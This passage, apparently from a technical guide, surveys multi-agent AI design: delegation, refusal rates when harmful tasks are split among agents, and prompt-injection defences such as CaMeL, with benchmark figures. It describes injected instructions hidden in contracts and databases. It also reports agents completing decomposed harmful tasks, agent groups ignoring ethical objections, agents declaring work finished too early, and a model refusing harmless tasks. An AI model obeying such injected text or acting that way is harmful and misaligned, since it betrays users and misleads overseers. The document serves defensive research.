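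Long delegation chains make monitoring harder. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, A may be unable to observe C. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and send A a signed report. The signature proves that B wrote the report, but not that the report is true. Since agents' reports are often unreliable, A would still need to inspect some of C's work.

Each time an agent delegates part of its task, it should pass on only the permissions that part needs. A contract executor, for example, would get read access to only its own ten files, even if the coordinator could open every file in the company. The system should be able to revoke permissions from every agent in the chain, and for high-stakes work they should expire with the task.

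Responsibility, by contrast, doesn't shrink. B answers to A for C's work, even when C is to blame for a failure. The framework places "liability firebreaks" at fixed points in a long chain, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or halt and ask a person for new authority. A model can't pay damages, so accepting liability only makes sense if a company or person would pay them. Within one company's system, halting is the more practical option.

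The person also needs real control. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a chain merely to take the blame. A manager who must click through 1,200 requests would be in that position. Much of the rest of their framework concerns markets where agents bid for work and post deposits. A company running its own executors doesn't need such markets.

### Planners and workers at Cursor

Cursor has changed its mind several times about who may alter a plan. The company describes this in three accounts from 2026, and the figures are its own. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a system in which all agents began as equals and claimed tasks in a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, mostly because they were waiting for access to the file. They also avoided difficult tasks.

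Cursor then separated planners, which created tasks, from workers, which carried them out. A judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. According to *Towards self-driving codebases*, the slowest worker held up each cycle, and agents that had gone in the wrong direction couldn't correct themselves until the next one. Cursor next had one agent plan and manage everything continuously. That agent had too many jobs, and sometimes stopped for no reason or declared the project finished too early.

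In the design Cursor settled on, planners can hand part of their area to further planners, while workers have no information about the larger system. A worker's final report includes concerns and any departures from its task, and the planner receives the report even if it considers its own work done. Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors nearly halted the system, so Cursor accepted a small, steady error rate and recommends a clean-up before release.

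The agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. When Willison tried the browser, it ran and displayed Google's homepage mostly correctly, but the buttons were unstyled and one had a huge plus sign near it.

In July 2026, Cursor gave workers more freedom. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes a system in which planners make the design decisions, but workers may make a small change outside their task if they leave a comment explaining it. Code that depends on the old design then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for that code find the comment and adapt. Workers don't have to wait for approval, but the method relies on the compiler to reveal the consequences of a change. Contracts have no compiler, so if an executor working on them changed the definition of "short notice", nothing would alert the others.

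Cursor compared its old and new systems by having them rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of an outside test suite, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. The two systems differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the workers' freedom contributed.

With the model Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 changes to the code in about two hours, roughly 70 times as many as the new one. It also had more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' changes before Cursor paused it, while the new system had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. A supervisor who measured progress by the number of changes would have stopped the new system instead of the old one.

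## Recognising a harmful task after it has been divided

An executor can report a file missing from its own folder, but its context may contain no sign of a harmful purpose. Suppose someone at the company wants the contact details in the 200 contracts in order to harass suppliers' staff. A single agent given this request would probably refuse. An executor asked only to list the contact names in ten contracts has no reason to refuse, because it could get the same brief from someone updating an address book. The coordinator has the full request, but its job is to plan the work, and if it does that without judging the request, no agent in the system will have judged it.

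Attackers have already exploited the difficulty of recognising a harmful task after it has been divided. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites a November 2025 espionage campaign that misused Claude Code.

### Refusals in 13 arrangements of agents

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) measured how the arrangement of agents affects refusals. They took harmful requests from three existing tests for single agents: 100 tasks in a web browser, 160 programming tasks and 44 tasks on a desktop computer. They compared 13 arrangements, which differed in the agents' roles, who could communicate with whom, and how much of the earlier work agents could see. They tested six models on the browser tasks, three of them on the desktop tasks and two on the programming tasks.

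In each run, the system refused during planning, refused during execution, carried out some harmful actions without finishing, or completed the harmful task. Separate harmless tasks measured ordinary performance. The agents' instructions didn't mention safety, so any refusal came from the model's training.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o. In each cell, the number before the slash is the percentage of harmful tasks completed, and the number after it is the percentage refused during planning. A specialist is an executor with only some of the tools.

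| Arrangement | Browser | Programming | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10 / 75 | 9.4 / 84.4 | 4.5 / 68.2 |
| Coordinator and one executor | 5 / 94 | 14.4 / 53.1 | 2.3 / 65.9 |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 38 / 40 | 25.6 / 14.4 | 4.5 / 75.0 |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31 / 45 | 17.5 / 25.6 | 9.1 / 63.6 |
| Four specialists in a fixed sequence | 16 / 53 | 42.5 / 8.1 | 15.9 / 65.9 |
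| Four specialists as peers | 7 / 78 | 20.6 / 33.1 | 13.6 / 70.5 |

In the browser tests, the drop from 10% to 5% with a single executor could be chance, but the rise to 38% with two specialists is far too large for that. Ordinary performance was 92.9% for one agent and 95.2% with two specialists, so a designer who tested only harmless tasks would have no warning. (With a single executor it dipped to 83.3% in this version and stayed at 92.9% in another.)

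The executors' narrow view is the obvious explanation, but the browser figures point first to the coordinator. It had the full request in every case, yet it refused 94% of the harmful tasks when it had one executor and only 40% when it had two specialists. The specialists then refused 2 of the 60 tasks that reached them. The single agent was no more alert once it had started, and refused 1 of its remaining 25. If the coordinator had refused 75% of the tasks, as the single agent did, and the specialists had still refused one in 30, harmful actions would have begun in

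25% × 58/60 ≈ 24%

of the tasks, the same as for the single agent. The actual figure was 58%. By this estimate, nearly all of the increase came from the coordinator accepting tasks that a single agent would have refused.

Hagag and colleagues call this a responsibility gap, in which the coordinator divides the task without judging it and the executors can't judge a goal they haven't seen. Isolating the executors removes a second chance to refuse the task. It is still unclear why the coordinator refused so much less often when it worked with specialists. Giving instructions one action at a time doesn't explain it, because a coordinator that directed a single executor this way still refused 82% of the browser tasks.

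In the programming tests, every arrangement with several agents completed more harmful tasks than one agent did. Two specialist executors refused about four in ten of the tasks that reached them, probably because part of a malicious program can still look malicious, while a single click in a browser rarely does. The fixed sequence, which had no coordinator, completed the most harmful tasks, at 42.5%. Hagag and colleagues suspect that the work already looked routine by the time it reached the later agents.

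The desktop results are much weaker evidence. The rise from 4.5% to 9.1% with four specialists is only from two tasks to four. GPT-4o also completed almost none of the ordinary desktop tasks, so it may have failed at some harmful ones because it lacked the skill.

A coordinator can also make a system safer. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) compared a single GPT-4o agent with up to three ready-made coordinator systems on four sets of harmful tasks. The coordinator system completed fewer tasks than the single agent in 8 of the 11 comparisons. On AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful requests, the single agent completed 57%, while two of the coordinator systems completed 29% and 19%. In one of these two systems the coordinator stopped most of the requests, and in the other the executors stopped about half.

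The size of the pieces into which a task is divided may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. On web tasks, 66% of runs drew no objection from any agent when executors received one action at a time, compared with 30% in a system that gave them larger pieces. Arora and colleagues argue that single actions hide the task's purpose from the executor, but the two systems also planned differently.

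### Access to the goal and access to the history

In Hagag and colleagues' browser tests, four peers that could see the whole goal refused 78% of the harmful tasks during planning and completed 7%. A coordinator with the same four specialists refused 45% and completed 31%. This supports telling executors the goal, although the peers also had no coordinator, which may have affected the results. The peers also performed worse on ordinary tasks, at 81.0% against 97.6% for the coordinator system. In the other two environments, the peers refused slightly more harmful tasks during planning but also completed slightly more, and those differences could be due to chance.

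Hagag and colleagues also compared private memory, where agents could see only their own earlier reasoning, with shared memory, where they could see the full history of every agent's actions and reasoning. They tested this with two arrangements (a coordinator with specialists, and peers) in three environments, which gave six comparisons.

Completed harm fell consistently in only one of the six comparisons, the peers doing programming tasks, where it went from 20.6% to 19.4% to 15.0%. That drop, from 33 tasks to 24, could be chance. Harm rose in two comparisons, one of them from six desktop tasks to seven and then eight, and showed no clear trend in the other three. Designers therefore have little reason to expect that sharing memory will either make a system refuse more or reliably do damage.

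A history of steps may be a poor substitute for the original request. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested this on computer tasks with harmless instructions, where the danger came from the surroundings or the outcome. For example, a document that the agent had to forward might contain passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone caused harm on 73.0% of 300 tasks in at least one of three runs. It did so on 92.7% as an executor under a GPT-5 coordinator, and on about 91% when Sonnet filled both roles.

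Ding and colleagues then took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when alone but never as an executor. They gave a single Sonnet agent different versions of the instructions.

| Instructions | Tasks with a harmful outcome |
|---|---|
| The user's original request | 27.9% |
| The coordinator's complete list of subtasks | 79.1% |
| The request as Sonnet reconstructed it from that list | 86.1% |

These were the tasks on which the two setups had differed most, so the selection exaggerates the gap. Still, neither the complete list nor asking the model to work out what the user wanted restored the refusals. Shared memory could fail for the same reason if it records the steps but the executor never gets the user's own words.

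### Whether better training removes the problem

Newer and better-trained models completed far fewer harmful tasks in Hagag and colleagues' browser tests. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% in any arrangement, and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. With two specialists, the completion rate rose from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B. In the programming tests, GPT-5.4 completed no harmful task in any arrangement with a coordinator.

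The 3% figure leaves out harmful tasks that were only partly carried out. In one browser arrangement with a coordinator and a single executor, GPT-5.4 completed 3% of the harmful tasks and carried out some harmful actions in another 25%. Alone, it completed none and carried out some harmful actions in 3%. An unfinished task can still do damage if the model has already sent a message or deleted a file. On desktop, GPT-5.4 completed seven harmful tasks (15.9%) with a single executor and five (11.4%) alone. The difference is too small to attribute to delegation, but both rates show that the model's near-perfect record on programming tasks didn't carry over to every environment.

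Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, found that delegation had opposite effects on different models. They tested six models on 49 requests that they judged harmful, first using a single agent and then using a coordinator that could delegate to an executor running on the same model. The rate of full execution rose from 31% to 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 14% to 63% for Qwen3-Max. It fell from 20% to 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose coordinator refused most of the requests.

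Two features of the experiment inflate the increases. First, the coordinators worked under pressure to finish, such as a deadline, and the single-agent test had no such pressure. Without it, DeepSeek's figure dropped to 47%, still well above 31%. Second, a task counted as fully executed if the executor did everything in its brief, even if the coordinator had removed the harmful part. GPT-5 rose from 22% to 37%, although its coordinator passed on a harmful intention in only 2% of the tasks. Ying and colleagues conclude that the coordinator often failed to remove the harm completely, but some of the executors' work may have been harmless.

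Better training therefore greatly reduces the problem, and for some models it may make a coordinator useful as a filter. Even so, a designer can't infer how a system will behave just from how its model behaves on its own.

### Groups of models with ordinary business goals

For most of the requests in these tests, the right answer was clearly to refuse. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied goals that a company could legitimately have but pursue in harmful ways. The study, led by Anthropic researchers, compared single agents with groups of communicating agents in different roles on ten consulting tasks, such as raising a bank's profits, and two software tasks.

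Groups running on Claude Opus 4.1 met the business goals better than single agents did but followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude less closely. On the consulting tasks, the groups scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues excluded the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also judged the groups' work less ethical.

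The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics. Agents with broader roles emailed their concerns, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan for a news recommender that maximised misinformation, although the agent had built a more balanced one itself. Adding a reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone objects.

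With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and groups nearly closed on the consulting tasks and on a task about treating hospital patients. On the consulting tasks, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the news recommender, single agents and groups improved by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for the two GPT models they tested, one of which scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

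These groups communicated a great deal, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of hiding information from executors. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that studies of this kind define alignment differently, and none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Some groups behave worse than a single agent running on the same model, by an amount that depends on the model and the task, but "aligned agents form misaligned groups" is therefore too strong a summary.

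### Design choices

The best time to judge a request is before anyone divides it. In Ding and colleagues' tests, agents that refused almost always did so at the start. The researchers also varied the size of the pieces on 80 tasks that one system had handled unsafely at least once. The coordinator refused 5 tasks when it delegated them in the smallest pieces and 15 when it delegated each job whole. Describing the whole job seems to make the danger easier to notice, but even then the coordinator accepted the other 65.

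A designer can therefore have a separate model judge whether the user's request is harmful, without also asking it to produce a plan. Hagag and colleagues didn't test such a check, so its benefit is uncertain. Adding a warning to the coordinator's instructions is simpler, but its effect is hard to predict. When Ying and colleagues told coordinators that they would be held responsible for their executors' actions, full execution fell from 78% to 22% for DeepSeek but rose from 37% to 53% for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure may again include harmless work. Giving the executors a safety instruction had little effect for either model.

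Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check made when the coordinator delegates a task. An executor receives the coordinator's instruction in place of a user's message, so any task looks authorised. A separate model therefore compares the delegated task with what the user asked for, and can block it before the executor starts. This model isn't shown the coordinator's explanations, which might otherwise lead it to approve the task. Anthropic gives no error rates for this check. When checking individual actions, the same model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done something risky without authorisation.

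Each brief should also state the purpose of the work. The coordinator might leave out the detail that would make an executor refuse, so a program could copy the user's request into the brief word for word. Ding and colleagues' comparison of the original request with the list of subtasks supports this, although they didn't test a brief that contained both. If the purpose is too sensitive to share, as the sale may be, the system has to rely more on the check before delegation. A user can also lie about the purpose.

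Knowing the purpose helps only if the system acts on a refusal. Arora and colleagues found that, in fewer than 5% of their programming tests, coordinators ignored an executor's refusal and gave the job to another executor. The software can prevent this by pausing the whole task after a refusal until a person has looked at it.

Some harm becomes visible only when the parts come together, so someone should review the assembled result against the original request. A list of contacts from ten contracts looks routine, but a file that combines the names, addresses and daily movements of one supplier's staff doesn't. Claude Code reviews an executor's full action history when the executor finishes, partly because hostile text in a document may have misled it. If the review finds a problem, Claude Code still returns the results, but with a warning. A final review comes too late to prevent irreversible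 actions, such as sending an email.

The designer should test the whole system as well as its models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, treats the complete run as the unit of evaluation. It also warns that a failure doesn't prove that the interaction between agents caused it. To check whether it did, the designer can give the same harmful requests to a single agent. The designer should also record partial harm and which agent refused, as Hagag and colleagues did.

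The test should include harmless requests too. One defence that Ding and colleagues tried cut harmful outcomes from 100% to 24% on 50 difficult tasks, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks. The designer should repeat the test after moving executors to a cheaper model. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found that the weakest agent determined how safe Claude Code and Codex were, though it tested whether agents could be talked out of correct answers, not whether they refused harmful tasks.

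Even a perfect score gives only limited reassurance, because a system that completes 3% of harmful tasks would still complete none in a test of 100 about one time in 20.

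## Keeping untrusted text away from the coordinator

Even when the user's request is harmless, a document can contain instructions. For example, a supplier's contract might include a line telling any AI system that reads it to record a longer notice period. When a model obeys such text as though it came from the user, this is called prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the problem to how models receive their input. The user's request and the document arrive as one sequence of tokens, and no known method reliably makes a model obey one part and only read the other.

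Filters that look for suspicious text help, but Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is still not secure, because an attacker can look for the 1% that get through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise argues for protecting the whole system instead of relying on the model. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues propose the general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects.

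A coordinator and its executors can follow this rule if the coordinator plans without reading the documents and the executors read them without access to tools. Ordinary context isolation isn't enough, because the coordinator still reads the executors' reports, which can repeat instructions from the documents.

### Fixed plans and the two-model pattern

In the plan-then-execute pattern, an agent lists its actions before it sees any untrusted text. For example, an agent asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that text in a calendar entry can't add an action or change the recipient, but it can still change the email's contents.

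*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides the work between a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as $VAR2 and shows the privileged model only that name. The privileged model can then tell the controller to display $VAR2 without reading its contents. The privileged model may see the output itself only if software can verify it, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

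Willison called this solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks text to the privileged model would undo the protection. It also assumes that the user's request is safe, although users sometimes paste in text from elsewhere. Context minimisation helps with this. For example, a system can turn a customer's request into a database query and then delete the request, so its wording can't influence the reply.

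### CaMeL step by step

The two-model pattern still lets untrusted text affect what the assistant does. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan, but if someone has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the wrong address, and the assistant will then send the document to a stranger.

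CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), closes this gap in four steps.

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of the language Python. In simplified form, the program for Bob's document is:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
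address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes, type=Email)
title   = quarantined_model("Which document?", notes, type=Text)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=fetch(title))
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Where the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to return a value of the stated type.

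3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value inherits the labels of whatever it came from, so the address is as untrusted as the notes.

4. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call. The policy for emails might accept only trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve it.

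*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can change only the value of a variable, and that the policies limit what the plan can do with that value. CaMeL checks its policies during the run, so a long job may fail at its last step. CaMeLoT also checks the whole program before anything runs. If one path through the program would break a rule, for instance by acting without the required approval, the privileged model receives a description of that path and can repair the plan.

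### Results and costs on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging systems, and 949 combinations of a task with an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o without a defence completed 83.0% of ordinary tasks, and 57.7% of attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL, the figures were 53.6% and 0%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues took the CaMeL figures from its developers because they couldn't fully reproduce them, so the size of the drop is approximate. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

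Much of the loss comes from the policies. The table combines results on banking tasks from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) with results on messaging tasks from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026).

| Ordinary tasks | Model | Completed without policies | Completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (16 tasks, three runs each) | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking (16 tasks, three runs each) | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
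| Messaging (21 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Messaging (21 tasks) | GPT-5.4 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |

If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number is in a file, the number is untrusted and the policy blocks the payment, even when nobody has attacked the system. In practice, the system could ask the user for approval in some of these cases, at the risk of alarm fatigue.

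The policies added little measured security in return. In Garby and colleagues' completed runs, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without policies and none of 588 with them. In about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attack needs an action that the plan would not normally contain, so the fixed plan should stop it without any policy. But a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks can't show how often a determined attacker would manage to plant a false account number.

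CaMeL is also slow and uses many tokens. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 with Llama 3.3 70B, at least ten times as long as an undefended agent took. *CapLite* (2026), a test on small models, reports that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 without a defence.

A simpler defence seems to score better. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a model to remove suspicious instructions from everything the tools returned. No attack on GPT-4o in AgentDojo succeeded, and the agent still completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks. But they argue that the benchmarks' attacks are too weak, and they propose stronger ones that adapt to the defence. The case for CaMeL therefore depends more on the kinds of attack its design rules out than on its scores.

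Some 2026 work tries to keep the guarantee while letting the agent complete more tasks. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plan can state in advance that a particular untrusted value is acceptable for a particular purpose. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, the attack succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. They also found gaps in CaMeL's labels. For instance, its interpreter updates labels only on the branch that a program takes, but skipping a branch can also reveal a secret. A computer-checked proof shows that their own interpreter prevents this kind of leak.

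Copying only one part of CaMeL may not help. *INFUSE* (2026) gave ordinary agents a CaMeL-style check on commands, without the separate planner and reader, and found no measurable protection. That result applies only to this adaptation.

### From one executor's result to another's brief

CaMeL protects a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving it to every agent doesn't protect a system with a coordinator. In the paper's example, one executor reads a database of job applicants and another sends messages. The coordinator's planner never sees the database text, but its program pastes a summary of that text into the second executor's brief. The second executor treats its brief as a trusted user request, so its planner reads an instruction hidden in the database and adds a step that emails an outsider.

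The remedy is to split each brief into a message and a set of variables. The executor's planner can read the message, which contains only trusted text. All tool output goes into the variables, which the planner can use by name but can't read. The interpreter enforces this split by rejecting any message that depends on a tool's output.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo with a coordinator and two to four executors. They set no policies, so the results show the effect of the fixed plans alone. Each table cell gives figures for no defence, CaMeL in each agent, and CaMeL with split briefs, in that order.

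| Model | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |

Every attack that still succeeded with CaMeL in each agent passed through a brief, and splitting the briefs stopped all of them. Adding split briefs lowered Fable 5's score slightly and the scores of the two older models by over 13 points. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% with no defence and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

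Using the defence lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 21 points, although every attack had failed without the defence. It could still be useful, because attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested in a large public competition that Peters-Gill and colleagues cite.

### What the fixed plan does and doesn't guarantee

If the software works as designed, untrusted text can't add an action to the plan or change the order of its steps. It can still change values, and a value can decide which of the planned branches the program takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. In their system, a model reports what is on the screen, and a misleading web page can make it report something false. The program then takes a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation.

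Policies can't prevent every harmful value either. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever a letter demands, and someone has replaced the letter, the payment is still what the user requested. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent worked this way. CaMeL is not designed to prevent such attacks.

This defence is poorly suited to tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads, because the planner has to foresee every possibility. Foerster and colleagues' plans for using a computer needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading undefended models. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, most failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes an executor couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a nearby date instead,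 and the coordinator's program continued as normal.

Less strict designs let the planner see more. FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), hides a result only if showing it would make the planner's context less trusted or more confidential. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) lets the main agent read everything but checks its actions against those an isolated planner derived from the user's request. On the InjecAgent benchmark, this reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%, with false alarms in 1.49% of cases. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether agents complete ordinary tasks, so PlanGuard's effect on useful work remains unclear.

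### A contract with a sentence for the reading model

Suppose contract 57 lets the supplier leave on 30 days' notice, but its annex contains an instruction for AI systems to record 180 days instead and to email the results of the review to an outside address. The table shows what this instruction could do in four versions of the review.

| Design | Send the email | Change the entry for contract 57 | Change other entries |
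|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reads all the contracts and can send email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The coordinator can send email and reads free-text reports | Yes, if a report repeats the sentence | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed plan, executors without tools, ten contracts each | No | Yes | Yes, in the same bundle |
| Fixed plan, executors without tools, one contract each | No | Yes | No |

In both versions with a fixed plan, the coordinator writes a program before anyone opens a contract. The program gives each executor the text of its contracts and annexes, and accepts only a whole number of days or "cannot tell" for each contract. Neither answer can carry the sentence back to the coordinator. The program then builds the table and emails it to the manager, and it has no step that emails anyone else. If each executor gets only one contract, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call map-reduce, the sentence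 can't affect the answer for any other contract, but the system has to send 200 briefs instead of 20.

But the executor may still return 180. That is a valid number, so contract 57 drops off the manager's list. Asking two more executors might not help, because they would read the same sentence. A plain text search would be a better check. It could flag every contract that mentions a period of 60 days or less near the words "notice" or "terminate" but has a higher number in the table. The search can't follow instructions in a contract, but it would raise some false alarms and miss unusual wording.

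The executor might also ignore the sentence without mentioning it, but the manager would want to know that the supplier may have tried to manipulate the review. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecFid* that a model that doesn't obey embedded text may have treated it as data or silently dropped it, and that most security tests can't distinguish the two. According to their project page, *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*, one training method made two Llama models resist 99.3% of embedded instructions, but the models handled the text faithfully only 71% to 74% of the time.

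The manager therefore still needs the exact wording and the notes from the report form. The program can put these in her copy of the table and give the coordinator only the numbers and fixed choices. The coordinator can then no longer resolve doubtful entries by reading the quotations, so the manager or another executor without tools has to do it.

The coordinator also can't open three sample contracts before it plans. Someone has to tell it that some orders depend on master agreements, so it can include a branch for them. In that branch, an executor picks the master agreement from the list of files in the folder, and the program gives the order and the agreement to a new executor. If an order refers to a letter that nobody expected, the program has no branch for it and enters "cannot tell". An executor that has to stop can report the number of the stopping condition, but the passage that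 explains the problem has to go to the manager.
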